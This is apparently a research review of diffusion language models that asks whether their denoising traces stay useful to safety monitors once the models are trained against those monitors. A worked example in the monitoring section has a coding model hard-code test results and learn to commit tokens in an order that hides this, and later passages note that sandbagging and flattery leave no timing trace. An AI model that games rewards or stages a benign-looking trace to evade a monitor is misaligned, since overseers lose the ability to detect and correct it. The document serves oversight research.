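# Training diffusion language models against monitors of their denoising trace: can commitment order be made to mislead?

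## How diffusion language models write text and what their denoising trace records

A diffusion language model fills a whole block of text at once and then improves it over a number of passes. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, from left to right, and never go back. A diffusion model can settle the end of a sentence before its beginning, and some can change words they have already settled. Each generation therefore leaves a record, called the denoising trace, of which tokens came first and which ones changed. Somebody supervising the model could check the trace for signs of misbehaviour, and a developer could train the model until the trace shows none. It is an open question how useful the trace would still be to a supervisor after such training.

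Diffusion comes from image generation, where a model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Text diffusion models include Gemini Diffusion from Google DeepMind, Mercury from Inception Labs, and LLaDA and Dream, which much academic work uses. In 2026 Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma with open weights and published the model's sampling algorithm and a study of how transparent its reasoning is.

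The appeal is speed. An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text of L tokens into a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_L | x_1, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor requires one pass through the network, and when the model serves a single user, the processor spends most of that pass loading weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. A diffusion model uses those units to process many positions at once. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports that a pass over 256 positions takes 3.2 times as long as a single-token pass of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which DiffusionGemma is derived. On one H100 chip, DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens per second, compared with 204 for Gemma 4. It loses some accuracy, scoring 69.1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench against Gemma 4's 77.1.

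### The denoising loop

A diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text. For each training example, the training procedure picks a noise level between 0 and 1, corrupts each token with that probability, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the original tokens more probability. To generate text, the model reverses the corruption, starting from a canvas, a fixed-length block of token positions filled with noise.

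In each denoising step, the network reads the prompt and the entire canvas and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every position. The sampler takes a candidate token from each distribution. A commit rule then selects a set of positions, A_t, and the sampler accepts, or commits, the candidates there. All other positions stay masked or receive fresh random tokens, and the next step starts from the new canvas. The commitment order is the order, across steps, in which positions first receive a committed token.

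Samplers need a commit rule because the network predicts all positions in parallel. The word drawn at one position cannot depend on the word drawn at another in the same step, so two words that are each plausible can clash. *SetCommit* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented sentence, "The plants … because they received … water for several weeks". In the first pass, the verb "grew" has probability 0.71 and the word "no" has 0.68. A rule that commits the four most probable words takes "grew" and leaves "no" for later, which makes the sentence likely to end up as nonsense. If the sampler instead commits "no" and leaves the verb open, "died" has probability 0.99 in the next pass. Both cases start from the same first-pass predictions and differ only in which words the sampler commits.

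Jin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *TraceQuery*, write the sequence of these choices over T steps as a trajectory,

τ = (A_0, A_1, …, A_{T−1})

and the probability of a text x under that trajectory as

p(x | τ) = ∏(t = 0 … T−1) ∏(i ∈ A_t) p_θ(x_i | x^(t))

Here x^(t) is the canvas at the start of step t, and θ denotes the network's weights. The outer product runs over the steps, and the inner product runs over the tokens that share a step, which are all predicted from the same canvas. If every A_t contains exactly one position and the positions come in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the formula has the same form as the autoregressive product above.

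The trajectory τ contains only positions, not words, so two runs can share a trajectory and end in different texts. The formula also assumes that each position commits once and permanently, so the set of open positions M_t only shrinks: M_{t+1} = M_t \ A_t.

### Two kinds of noise, and revision

Masked diffusion puts a placeholder token at every open position. Uniform diffusion, which some papers call multinomial, fills the open positions with random tokens from the vocabulary. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* presents masking as the more rigid design because a token that has replaced a mask stays, even if the surrounding text later makes it wrong. In uniform diffusion, the network treats every token on the canvas as a possible error, and the sampler can still replace any of them.

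That contrast holds for the plain algorithms, but masked samplers can also revise. Feng and colleagues' sampler masks an earlier token again if the network's support for it has dropped sharply. Undoing a commitment this way is called revision, or remasking. If R_t is the set of positions the sampler reopens at step t, the set of masked positions becomes M_{t+1} = (M_t \ A_t) ∪ R_t.

The type of noise determines what a trace has to record. When the noise consists of mask tokens, the masks show which positions are still open. Random noise tokens look the same as committed ones, so the log has to store separately which positions the model has accepted.

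DiffusionGemma uses "multinomial (or uniform) diffusion rather than masked diffusion", according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), the documentation of the public implementation, confirms this. The sampler fills a new canvas with random tokens from the vocabulary and puts new random tokens wherever it has not accepted a candidate. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) calls DiffusionGemma a masked diffusion model, but the error has little effect on the paper's measurements, which record what the sampler accepted at each call. Where the paper says that a position returns to the masked state, the position actually receives a random token.

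### Commit rules and DiffusionGemma's sampler

The simplest commit rule finds the position where the network's top token has the highest probability, commits that token, and repeats. To go faster, a sampler can commit the top two or sixteen positions in each step. Either way, the rule scores each position separately, without accounting for how the tokens fit together.

DiffusionGemma uses an entropy bound. The entropy of a distribution, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how undecided it is: zero if one token has all the probability, and larger as the probability spreads out. At each step the sampler sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts the largest number k for which

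(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_k) − H_k ≤ 0.1

The left-hand side is an upper bound on how much information the k tokens carry about one another. Keeping it small means the sampler commits tokens together only when they are close to independent, which is when predicting them in parallel does no harm.

The 0.1 limits the sum of the accepted positions' entropies, excluding the largest, so a single position's entropy can exceed 0.1. If six positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.61, 0.90 and 1.50, the first three add up to 0.08, and the sampler also accepts the fourth because its entropy is left out of the sum. An entropy of 0.61 corresponds to roughly a 70–30 split between two tokens. Accepting the fifth position would bring the sum to 0.69, so the sampler stops after the fourth. Because the rule excludes the largest entropy, the sampler commits at least one position at every step, however high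 its entropy.

The canvas has 256 positions, and the sampler takes at most 48 steps, with an average of about 12. The temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, which sharpens the distributions. The loop ends early once the average entropy over the canvas is no more than 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The network also passes its predicted probabilities to the next step as vectors, a mechanism called self-conditioning, so information passes between steps through these vectors as well as through the visible tokens.

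In DiffusionGemma, accepting a token does not commit the sampler to it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sampler recomputes the accepted set from scratch at each step. A position can drop out of the set and turn back into noise, or stay in the set and change its token, because the sampler draws new candidates for every position at every step. The final text is the most probable token at each position in the last pass, whether or not the sampler ever accepted a candidate there. A log of acceptances alone can therefore miss tokens that appear in the final text.

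Answers longer than 256 tokens take several canvases. When the model finishes one, it freezes it, appends it to the prompt and starts the next. The model can commit tokens in any order within a canvas, but it completes the canvases strictly from left to right, so an answer of 1,000 tokens leaves at least four separate traces.

### A canvas of six positions

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime and wants the answer first, then the reason. The canvas starts with six masked positions. At each step the sampler commits the two most probable open positions and reopens any committed position whose token has fallen below a probability of 0.1. The numbers are invented, and □ marks an open position.

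| Step t | Canvas at the start | Commits (A_t) | Reopens (R_t) | Prediction at position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | 1 "Yes", 6 "." | none | Yes 0.60, No 0.40 |
| 1 | Yes □ □ □ □ . | 2 ":", 4 "×" | none | Yes 0.55, No 0.45 |
| 2 | Yes : □ × □ . | 3 "7", 5 "13" | 1 "Yes" | Yes 0.05, No 0.95 |
| 3 | □ : 7 × 13 . | 1 "No" | none | Yes 0.02, No 0.98 |

The user receives "No: 7 × 13." The trajectory is τ = ({1, 6}, {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {1}), with one revision, R_2 = {1}.

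Someone who has only τ can see that position 1 committed at the first step and again at the last, but cannot tell that the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The commitment order shows even less. It uses only each position's first commitment, so it places the answer before the reason, although the "No" that the user reads came after the reason. The probability formula also no longer gives the probability of the final text, because its product now has seven factors for six positions, including one for the discarded "Yes".

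Real traces contain such reversals. Google DeepMind asked DiffusionGemma to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. The leading candidate for the answer changed from −1 to −15 and then to the correct −25, in five steps. Gemma 4 also began with −1 but could not revise it, so it added a correction after its working. Engels and colleagues saw DiffusionGemma change its count of the square numbers between 400 and 800 from 9 to 8 after the square roots of the endpoints had appeared further along the canvas.

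### What a log can hold

For each position, a program that watches the sampler can store:

- the commit step, meaning the first step at which the sampler accepted a token there;
- the entropy at commit, which in the example is 0.67 for the early "Yes" and 0.10 for the late "No";
- every revision, with its step and with the old and the new token;
- the runner-up tokens and their probabilities at each step, such as the "No" that stood at 0.45 in step 1, while the canvas read "Yes".

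Many positions share a commit step, and no log can put those in order, because they have none.

How much of the denoising trace an operator gets depends on the software. The Hugging Face implementation can stream the intermediate drafts, but it returns empty fields for the network's raw scores, which are needed to calculate entropy and identify the runner-up token. Asaria and colleagues therefore attached their own recorder to the function that accepts tokens. They logged first acceptances and entropies for 600 generations and found that only 220 had no commitments undone. Engels and colleagues built a viewer that shows the most probable tokens at each position and step.

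A full log is very large because the vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so one pass over one canvas yields some 67 million probabilities. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens per position still leaves around 25,000 entries for a canvas that took 12 steps, compared with 256 tokens of finished text. Engels and colleagues note that a monitor that has to read the intermediate predictions needs much longer and more expensive prompts. Anyone who deploys such a monitor will be tempted to give it a summary instead, and the six-position example shows how much information a summary can lose.

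### Monitors, rewards and obfuscation

A monitor is a program or a second model that reads what a model produces and scores how suspicious it is. For autoregressive models, it usually reads the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A trajectory monitor reads the denoising trace.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the weights makes high-reward outputs more likely. DiffusionGemma's training included a stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics and coding among other things. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. As a clear case, Engels and colleagues describe a model that passes the unit tests for an impossible coding task, which it can only do by subverting the tests.

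Training pressure is any route by which a monitor's score, or something correlated with it, changes the model's weights or its sampler. A developer can apply it openly, by subtracting the score from the reward, or less deliberately, for instance by removing flagged outputs from the data for the next round of training. It can change the sampler because the unmasking policy, the rule that selects what to commit next, can itself be a trained network. Obfuscation is a learned change that lowers the monitor's score while the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect continues. In a diffusion model, it would produce a staged trace, one that looks benign and does not show how or when the model arrived at the outcome.

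Suppose a coding model copies the expected test results into its function instead of computing them. A trajectory monitor detects this because the model commits the copied values in the first steps, before there is any algorithm on the canvas. The developer then trains the model on the reward r − λs, where r is the share of tests passed, s is the monitor's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. The model can raise this reward either by no longer copying or by committing a loop and some variable names first and the copied values last. Both changes lower s, but on a hard problem, changing the order keeps r high where an honest attempt might fail. Telling the two apart requires a behavioural check, such as running the function on hidden tests, that measures what the output does without using the monitor's score.

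No published experiment appears to have trained a diffusion language model against a monitor of its denoising trace. Engels and colleagues propose a related experiment in their list of open problems. They suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during the denoising steps while hiding that reasoning from the final answer. This would train the model to conceal its reasoning deliberately, so that researchers could study it. Ordinary training against a monitor raises a different question, which is whether rewarding benign-looking traces changes the model's behaviour or only the trace.

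## What commitment order shows in models not trained against a monitor

Training can make a denoising trace less informative only if the trace was informative beforehand, so measuring obfuscation requires a baseline. In 2026, several groups studied the traces of DiffusionGemma, LLaDA and Dream without training the models against a monitor. Their clearest finding is that commitment order often shows whether a model committed to its answer before it committed to the reasoning that precedes the answer in the text.

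### How far DiffusionGemma writes from left to right

Asaria and colleagues drew their 600 DiffusionGemma generations from six kinds of task, with 20 prompts per task and five random seeds per prompt. They compared the step at which the sampler first accepted each token with the token's place in the text, using Kendall's rank correlation, called K here. Take every pair of tokens in a text. Let C be the number of pairs that committed in reading order, D the number that committed in the reverse order, and E the number that committed in the same step. With P = C + D + E,

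K = (C − D) / √(P · (P − E))

K is 1 if the tokens commit one at a time from left to right, around 0 if the order has nothing to do with position, and −1 if the model writes backwards. Asaria and colleagues found these averages:

| Task | K | Tokens committed per step | Pairs committed in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
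| Code from a description (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

DiffusionGemma therefore loosely follows reading order on most tasks. The exception is JSON, a format of named fields that programs use to exchange data.

The last column matters as much as the correlation. Based on the averages for mathematics, about 58 of every 100 pairs of tokens committed in reading order, 14 in the reverse order and 28 together. For JSON the figures are about 13, 15 and 72. Most pairs of tokens in a JSON output have no order because the sampler accepts the output in a few large batches. Ties also lower the maximum value of K. If half the pairs commit together and the rest commit in reading order, K is only 0.71.

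Unused space at the end of the canvas can distort the result far more. DiffusionGemma fills it with padding tokens, which commit very early. When Asaria and colleagues included the padding, K was about −0.9, as if the model wrote nearly everything backwards. They removed the padding before calculating the values in the table.

The padding shows the model's estimate of how long its answer will be. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model gave padding a probability of almost 100% at every position beyond 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability of padding at position i, the expected length is the sum of (1 − p_i) over the canvas. When they varied the number of sentences requested, this estimate was close to the final length after one step and almost exact after three.

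Summarising the log also changes how closely commitment order appears to follow text order. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens into blocks and ranked each block by its earliest commitment, the correlation for mathematics was 0.59 with blocks of four tokens and 0.91 with blocks of 64. To a monitor that receives only a coarse summary, the model would therefore appear to write almost strictly from left to right.

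The sampler undid 4,524 acceptances, an average of 7.5 per generation, but the median was only 2, so a minority of generations account for most of them. Leaving out every generation with an undone acceptance changed K only slightly, to 0.58 for mathematics and 0.39 for code completion.

### Answers that commit before their reasoning

A correlation over the whole text weights every token equally, but a supervisor may care mainly about the few tokens that state the answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) examines those tokens in LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, which are masked models, using samplers that never undid a commitment. The paper calls a response answer-first if the answer commits before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text.

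On 1,069 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 15.9% of responses were answer-first, meaning the model committed the answer early, when the prompt fixed the output format and allowed reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step", which is meant to make the model reason before answering, raised the share to 24.5%.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA-8B was answer-first in 73.9% of responses with a canvas of 512 tokens. It typically committed the answer after 23% of the denoising steps and the middle of the reasoning after 50%. But the order depended heavily on canvas length. With 256 or 512 tokens, the two LLaDA models committed 77% to 84% of their reasoning tokens after the answer. With 1,024 tokens, the share fell to 2% for LLaDA-8B and 6% for LLaDA-1.5. Dream-7B's share was at most 2% at every length.

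An alarm for answer-first responses would therefore go off far more often on a short canvas than on a long one, even with the same weights and questions. Anyone comparing traces from before and after training has to keep the prompt and canvas length fixed, or they will mistake a change of settings for an effect of training.

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) found that commitment order can differ even between two versions of one model. Among the GSM8K questions on which a model's output settled fastest, the correlation between a token's position and the time it settled was 0.988 for LLaDA-8B Base but 0.407 for LLaDA-8B Instruct. It was 0.999 for both versions of Dream.

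Early commitment can also cause errors. Yeom and colleagues tested a sampler that could commit only within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, which usually forces the reasoning to come first. With the format-only prompt, it corrected 59.5% of the errors the unrestricted sampler had made when it committed the answer first, compared with 16.4% of its other errors. The answer-first questions might differ from the rest in other ways, so they also ran a controlled experiment.

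The researchers turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems and gave the canvas 280 positions for reasoning and one for the answer letter. In one condition, they blocked the answer position until step 140 of 281. In the control, they blocked a reasoning token that would otherwise have committed at about the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.0%, compared with 87.5% in the control. Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 69.7%, compared with 55.8% in the control.

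Dream's gain is surprising because in ordinary text it commits almost no reasoning after the answer. But when the canvas reserved a position for the answer, Dream filled it very early, as the LLaDA models did. Commitment order depends on how the prompt and canvas lay out the answer as well as on the model.

### Does an early answer mean that the reasoning is decoration?

When a model commits to its answer first, the answer may still agree with the reasoning that follows, and the model may have needed some of that reasoning in draft form. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, one has to corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

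A follow-up experiment on DiffusionGemma did this by replacing a fraction of the reasoning positions with random tokens and holding those tokens fixed at every denoising step, so that the model could not repair them. As a baseline, the experimenters held the model's own reasoning fixed in the same way. They scored the reasoning as more load-bearing the more often the corrupted version changed the answer relative to the baseline. They then compared this score with the step after which the answer tokens stopped changing in normal runs.

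The model had typically settled the answer before the reasoning on problems where corruption barely affected the answer. On problems where corruption often changed the answer, which included most of the harder ones, the answer had stayed undecided until the reasoning was in place. The answer counted as settled at its last change, which is safer for DiffusionGemma than using the first commitment because its sampler can undo that commitment, as in the example about the number 91.

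This is the most direct evidence that the timing of an answer is informative about how DiffusionGemma reached it, but the sample covered only four families of problems: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and chains of several operations. The timings are medians over five seeds, the curves that compare answer and reasoning come from one run per problem, and language models rated the difficulty. Answers came later and depended more on the reasoning as problems got harder, so the result does not establish that, among equally hard problems, timing distinguishes reasoning the answer depends on from reasoning it does not.

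The corruption used random tokens, which are DiffusionGemma's ordinary noise, so the network has had extensive training in working around them. Fluent but false reasoning might change answers that random tokens do not.

An early answer can also be a mistake that the model failed to correct. DiffusionGemma did correct its count of square numbers, but Engels and colleagues also saw it commit to an answer and the words around it before the reasoning had settled. This often happened when a correction would have changed the number of tokens and shifted all the text after it. The commitment order looks the same whether the model committed to a guess too early or answered an easy question at once.

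### The order in which code takes shape

In code, the order has a different kind of meaning because the parts have recognisable functions. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function that finds a longest contiguous subarray, the model settled the function name and the code block markers first, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments that appear earlier in the function. They report that this pattern recurs across many coding prompts but give no count.

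A monitor for hard-coded test results, like the one in the earlier coding example, works only if honest solutions usually follow this pattern. The correlations for code in the table do not show whether they do, because K treats a loop and a comment alike. A usable baseline would need traces of honest and hard-coded solutions to the same problems, which none of these studies compares. Asaria and colleagues did not run the generated code, so their data does not even show which traces produced working programs.

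### Confidence and disagreement between runs

Asaria and colleagues also asked whether low entropy at commitment predicts a correct answer. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct generation has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give.

On mathematics the AUROC was 0.749 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.879). All the generations in the most confident third were correct, compared with 62% in the least confident third. On factual questions the AUROC was 0.471, which is no better than chance, but there were only nine wrong answers, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, it is plausible that a model can be as confident in a false fact as in a true one, whereas an arithmetic error is more likely to leave competing digits.

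Pooling all the tasks gave 0.437, as if confidence made errors slightly more likely, but differences between the tasks alone can produce this result. DiffusionGemma answered 76% of the mathematics questions and 91% of the factual ones correctly. If its entropies were generally lower on mathematics, low entropy would go with more errors in the pooled data, even though it goes with fewer within mathematics. A trajectory monitor that uses one threshold for all traffic could fail in the same way.

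Amador Díaz López used the trace to predict whether the model would give a different answer if it ran again. The study ran four versions of LLaDA and Dream 20 times on each of 400 questions, which gave 32,000 traces. For each trace, S(t) is the share of the final output that has reached its final form by time t, and the area under S(t) is large if the output settles early. A classifier given S at four points in a single run predicted whether the other 19 runs would disagree with each other, with an AUROC of 0.854. Prediction from the model and benchmark alone gave 0.753.

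Early settling predicted agreement between runs much better than slow settling predicted disagreement. Of the 419 cases (one model on one question) in which the output settled very early, 418 produced the same answer in about 90% of runs or more. Most of the slow cases also ended in one answer. GSM8K showed no significant relationship between early settling and agreement, and in outputs of more than one token the association was less than half as strong as in the full sample. For a one-token answer, the area only measures when that token appeared. The study also left out samplers that can revise, so its numbers do not carry over to DiffusionGemma.

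Other signals in the trace concern the drafts themselves. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, counted how many tokens the sampler remasked and how often the top prediction at a position changed, and they measured how far the meaning of the drafts lay from the final text. For T steps, with ŷ_t as the most probable text at step t, y as the final text and D as a measure of difference in meaning, the last score is

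u = (1/T) · Σ(t = 1 … T) D(ŷ_t, y)

A high score means that the model spent much of the run on drafts that differed in meaning from its final answer. Combined with the model's token probabilities, the score performed nearly as well as the best methods that sample many complete answers, with up to 100 times less computation. It needs no training, which is an advantage if *TRE* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in diffusion models, is right that trained detectors of this kind generalise poorly.

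### What hidden states add

A monitor can also use the network's hidden states, the vectors it calculates on the way to its predictions. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of four LLaDA models. At each denoising step, the method averages the hidden states over all positions into one vector, and a linear probe scores that vector as safe or unsafe.

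The probe is often wrong when its score stays close to the boundary between the two classes. The method therefore counts these hesitation steps,

n = number of steps s with |d_s| < m

where d_s is the distance from the boundary at step s and m is a fixed margin. If n is small, the majority of the step-by-step verdicts decides. Otherwise, a larger probe examines the stretch of the run that contains the hesitation. Hesitation measured this way predicted the linear probe's errors better than the entropy of the model's token predictions did.

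The full method reached F1 scores between 83 and 90 on two sets of prompts. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts the method caught with the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe. The reported scores average this with the same measure for safe prompts. Part of this performance came from using the whole run. On the WildGuardMix prompts, a linear probe given only the last step scored between 76.1 and 87.9, depending on the model. Averaging the hidden states over all steps raised the score by 1.0 to 3.3 points for three models and lowered it slightly for the fourth.

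The method performed worse on datasets it was not trained on. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored between 71.6 and 75.3 on ToxicChat and between 66.8 and 70.5 on OpenAI-Moderation. Llama Guard, a separate language model trained on the same data to classify unsafe text, scored 80.4 and 74.5.

We can learn little about commitment order from these results. The labels describe the user's prompt, so the probe learns to recognise a harmful request, whether or not the model complies with it. Averaging over positions also removes any record of which token came first. Liu and colleagues tested the probes with a sampler that remasked positions at random, and their method still outperformed every alternative they tried. That suggests the signal lies in how the network represents the request. An operator could keep such a probe as a check that does not depend on commitment order, although Liu and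 colleagues warn that an attacker might craft inputs that avoid hesitation and so never reach the larger probe.

### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on an existing set of monitorability tests, which measure how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what the model wrote. Some tests add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell if the hint changed the model's answer. Others use problems that require a known theorem and check whether the monitor can find it in the model's reasoning. The two models scored about the same.

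Gemma 4 wrote longer reasoning on every test, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma did well for the amount it wrote. The comparison leaves out six of the twelve datasets, mostly because at least one of the models did not react enough to the change in its input. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test that could have caught a model lying about a task it had not done, so the scores don't measure how visible such deception would be.

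The outputs also spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma completes from left to right, so much of its reasoning in these tests passed through finished text, as it does in Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues note that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower. The monitor saw only the finished reasoning and answer, so the result is a baseline for monitoring the finished text. The paper lists whether access to the intermediate predictions would help a monitor as an open problem.

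### Decisions that the order does not record

The commitment order can date a decision that has its own tokens, such as a final number, the end of a response or the main loop of a function. However, as Yeom and colleagues point out, the log shows when the sampler made a token permanently visible, not the order of calculations inside the network. A model may favour an answer for several steps before the sampler commits it, or work with a placeholder token that disappears from the final text.

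Many decisions that matter for safety have no such tokens. A model that flatters the user, or deliberately performs badly on a test, may do so across the whole response, so no single position marks when it made the choice. Commitment order can also be uninformative when the output is very short. When Yeom and colleagues asked for a direct answer, the response had seven ordinary tokens, and all three samplers they tested committed them in the same order. The canvas held no separate reasoning whose timing could be compared with the answer's.

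Commitment order may be especially uninformative about the actions of AI agents. Agents often operate software through structured calls written in JSON, the format in which DiffusionGemma committed 72% of token pairs together. Asaria and colleagues tested data output on 20 prompts and did not test agents, but if tool calls behave similarly, they would have the least order to inspect of anything an agent writes.

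Early settling also doesn't show that the outcome is good. Amador Díaz López found 78 cases in which the output settled early and nearly all runs agreed on a wrong answer. In 77 of them, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer. The 78 cases made up 13.4% of all incorrect cases, and neither the speed of settling nor the agreement between runs distinguished them from correct ones. A model that had settled on a harmful action could leave a similar trace without any training to hide it.

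## How a reward can change the order in which tokens are committed

Reinforcement learning can change the commitment order of a diffusion language model. Several groups have done this to get more correct answers or to finish in fewer denoising steps. None of their rewards included a monitor's score, so their results show that the order can be trained but not whether training can make it deceptive. The same algorithms could use a monitor's score as the reward, because they need only one number for each finished generation.

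### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of decisions. At each step the system is in some state, and a policy assigns a probability to each action it could take. In a diffusion model, the state is the prompt and the partly filled canvas x^(t), and the action is the choice of which positions to commit, A_t, and which tokens to put there. Committing them produces the next canvas. Once the canvas is full, a checker scores the finished text x.

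A trajectory monitor reads the tokens as well as the positions, so from here on τ stands for the whole sequence of canvases and actions. With R_task(x) for the score of the finished text and m(τ) for the monitor's score, the penalised reward from the earlier coding example becomes

R(τ) = R_task(x) − λ · m(τ)

Developers often add a term that holds the trained policy π near a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the policy before training:

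J(π) = E[R(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the traces that π generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln(π(τ) / π_ref(τ)) over the same traces. It is zero if both policies give every trace the same probability, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the weights along the gradient of the average reward. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, showed that for a masked model this gradient has two parts. If x̂_t denotes the candidate tokens that the network proposes at step t,

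∇E[R] = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ( ∇ ln p(A_t | x̂_t, x^(t)) + ∇ ln p(x̂_t | x^(t)) ) ]

The first term inside the sum changes which positions commit, and the second changes which tokens the network proposes. The monitor's score enters only through the factor R(τ), so the monitor can be a short program, a second language model or a person. R(τ) multiplies every decision in a run, so a penalty for one suspicious commitment also penalizes every other commitment in that run. Only averaging over many runs isolates the commitment that raised the score.

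The position term exists only if the sampler chooses positions with some randomness. Raajesh and colleagues therefore replaced the usual rule, which always commits the most probable tokens, with a random draw that favors more probable tokens. In the simplest version of their formula, if the candidates at two open positions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first is committed before the second 60% of the time. If training lowers the 0.9 to 0.4, that falls to 40%, even though the candidate tokens haven't changed.

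Earlier methods trained only the token term. Raajesh and colleagues constructed a small case in which this term is zero along a direction that would raise the reward, so a method that ignores the order would never find the improvement. They also trained LLaDA-8B with and without the position term. On GSM8K with 128-token outputs, the position term raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%. Across four benchmarks and three output lengths, the gain ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 points, while three random seeds on GSM8K differed by at most 0.2 points. The gain on GSM8K grew from 2.6 to 4.4 points when the sampler could choose among all 256 positions instead of working through blocks of 32.

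### Training the unmasking policy alone

A developer can also leave the token predictor unchanged and train a small separate network to choose which positions to commit. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) did this for LLaDA-8B with a 134-million-parameter network. The paper trained the network with GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

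The order learned by Hong and colleagues reached 81.7% accuracy on Sudoku, against 70.5% for committing the most confident position first and 61.6% for a random order. On GSM8K it beat the confidence rule by only 1.9 points, and on MATH-500 it tied with the best fixed rule at 28.4%. They suspect that Sudoku offers more to learn because some cells reliably constrain others, whereas mathematical text has no such regular structure.

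Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, trained a policy less than 0.01% of the size of the predictor. Its inputs are the probability of the top token at each position, which positions are still open, and the step number. It decides separately for each position whether to commit, so it also controls how many tokens are committed at each step. When LLaDA generated text in blocks of 32 positions, the policy only matched Fast-dLLM, a sampler that commits every token above a probability threshold. When all 256 positions were open, the policy solved about half of the GSM8K problems in around 12 passes, while the fixed rules solved at most 30% at that speed.

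For a monitor, the learned order matters more than the accuracy. Fast-dLLM tended to fill LLaDA's canvas from right to left when all positions were open, because the model's confidence in padding tokens is distorted. One of Jazbec and colleagues' policies learned to fill it from left to right on average, so training reversed the general direction of the commitment order without changing the predictor. The reward covered only correctness and speed, but this policy also trained on sample runs that went through the canvas block by block, which gave it examples of the left-to-right order.

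Training can also change which tokens are revised. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of about 0.3 million parameters that decides after each pass which tokens stay and which positions reopen. The policy adds a learned correction to the model's confidence at each position, and the sampler tends to keep the positions with the highest totals. The correction starts at zero, so training begins from an ordinary confidence rule, and the only reward is whether the final answer is correct. With eight passes, the policy reached 50.0% on GSM8K, compared with 38.3% for a version that could not revise. A reward based only on the final answer can therefore change the whole record of commitments and reversals that a monitor would read.

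An order policy can also be trained without reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026) masked parts of known texts and trained the policy to favour positions where the predictor's loss was low. If q_i is the policy's probability of choosing position i and ℓ_i is the predictor's loss on the correct token there, training minimises the sum of q_i · ℓ_i over the open positions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level. The method scored 93.8% on Sudoku with a network of 6 million parameters.

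The table collects the main comparisons. The rows use different models and settings, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | What training changed | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Order | Sudoku | 70.5% (most confident first) | 81.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | Order | GSM8K | 68.4% (most confident first) | 70.3% |
| Mohamud and colleagues | Order | Sudoku | 91.5% (best fixed rule) | 93.8% |
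| Shibaev and colleagues | Order and revisions | GSM8K, eight passes | 38.3% (order only) | 50.0% |
| Raajesh and colleagues | Tokens and order | GSM8K, 128 tokens | 78.0% (tokens only) | 81.0% |

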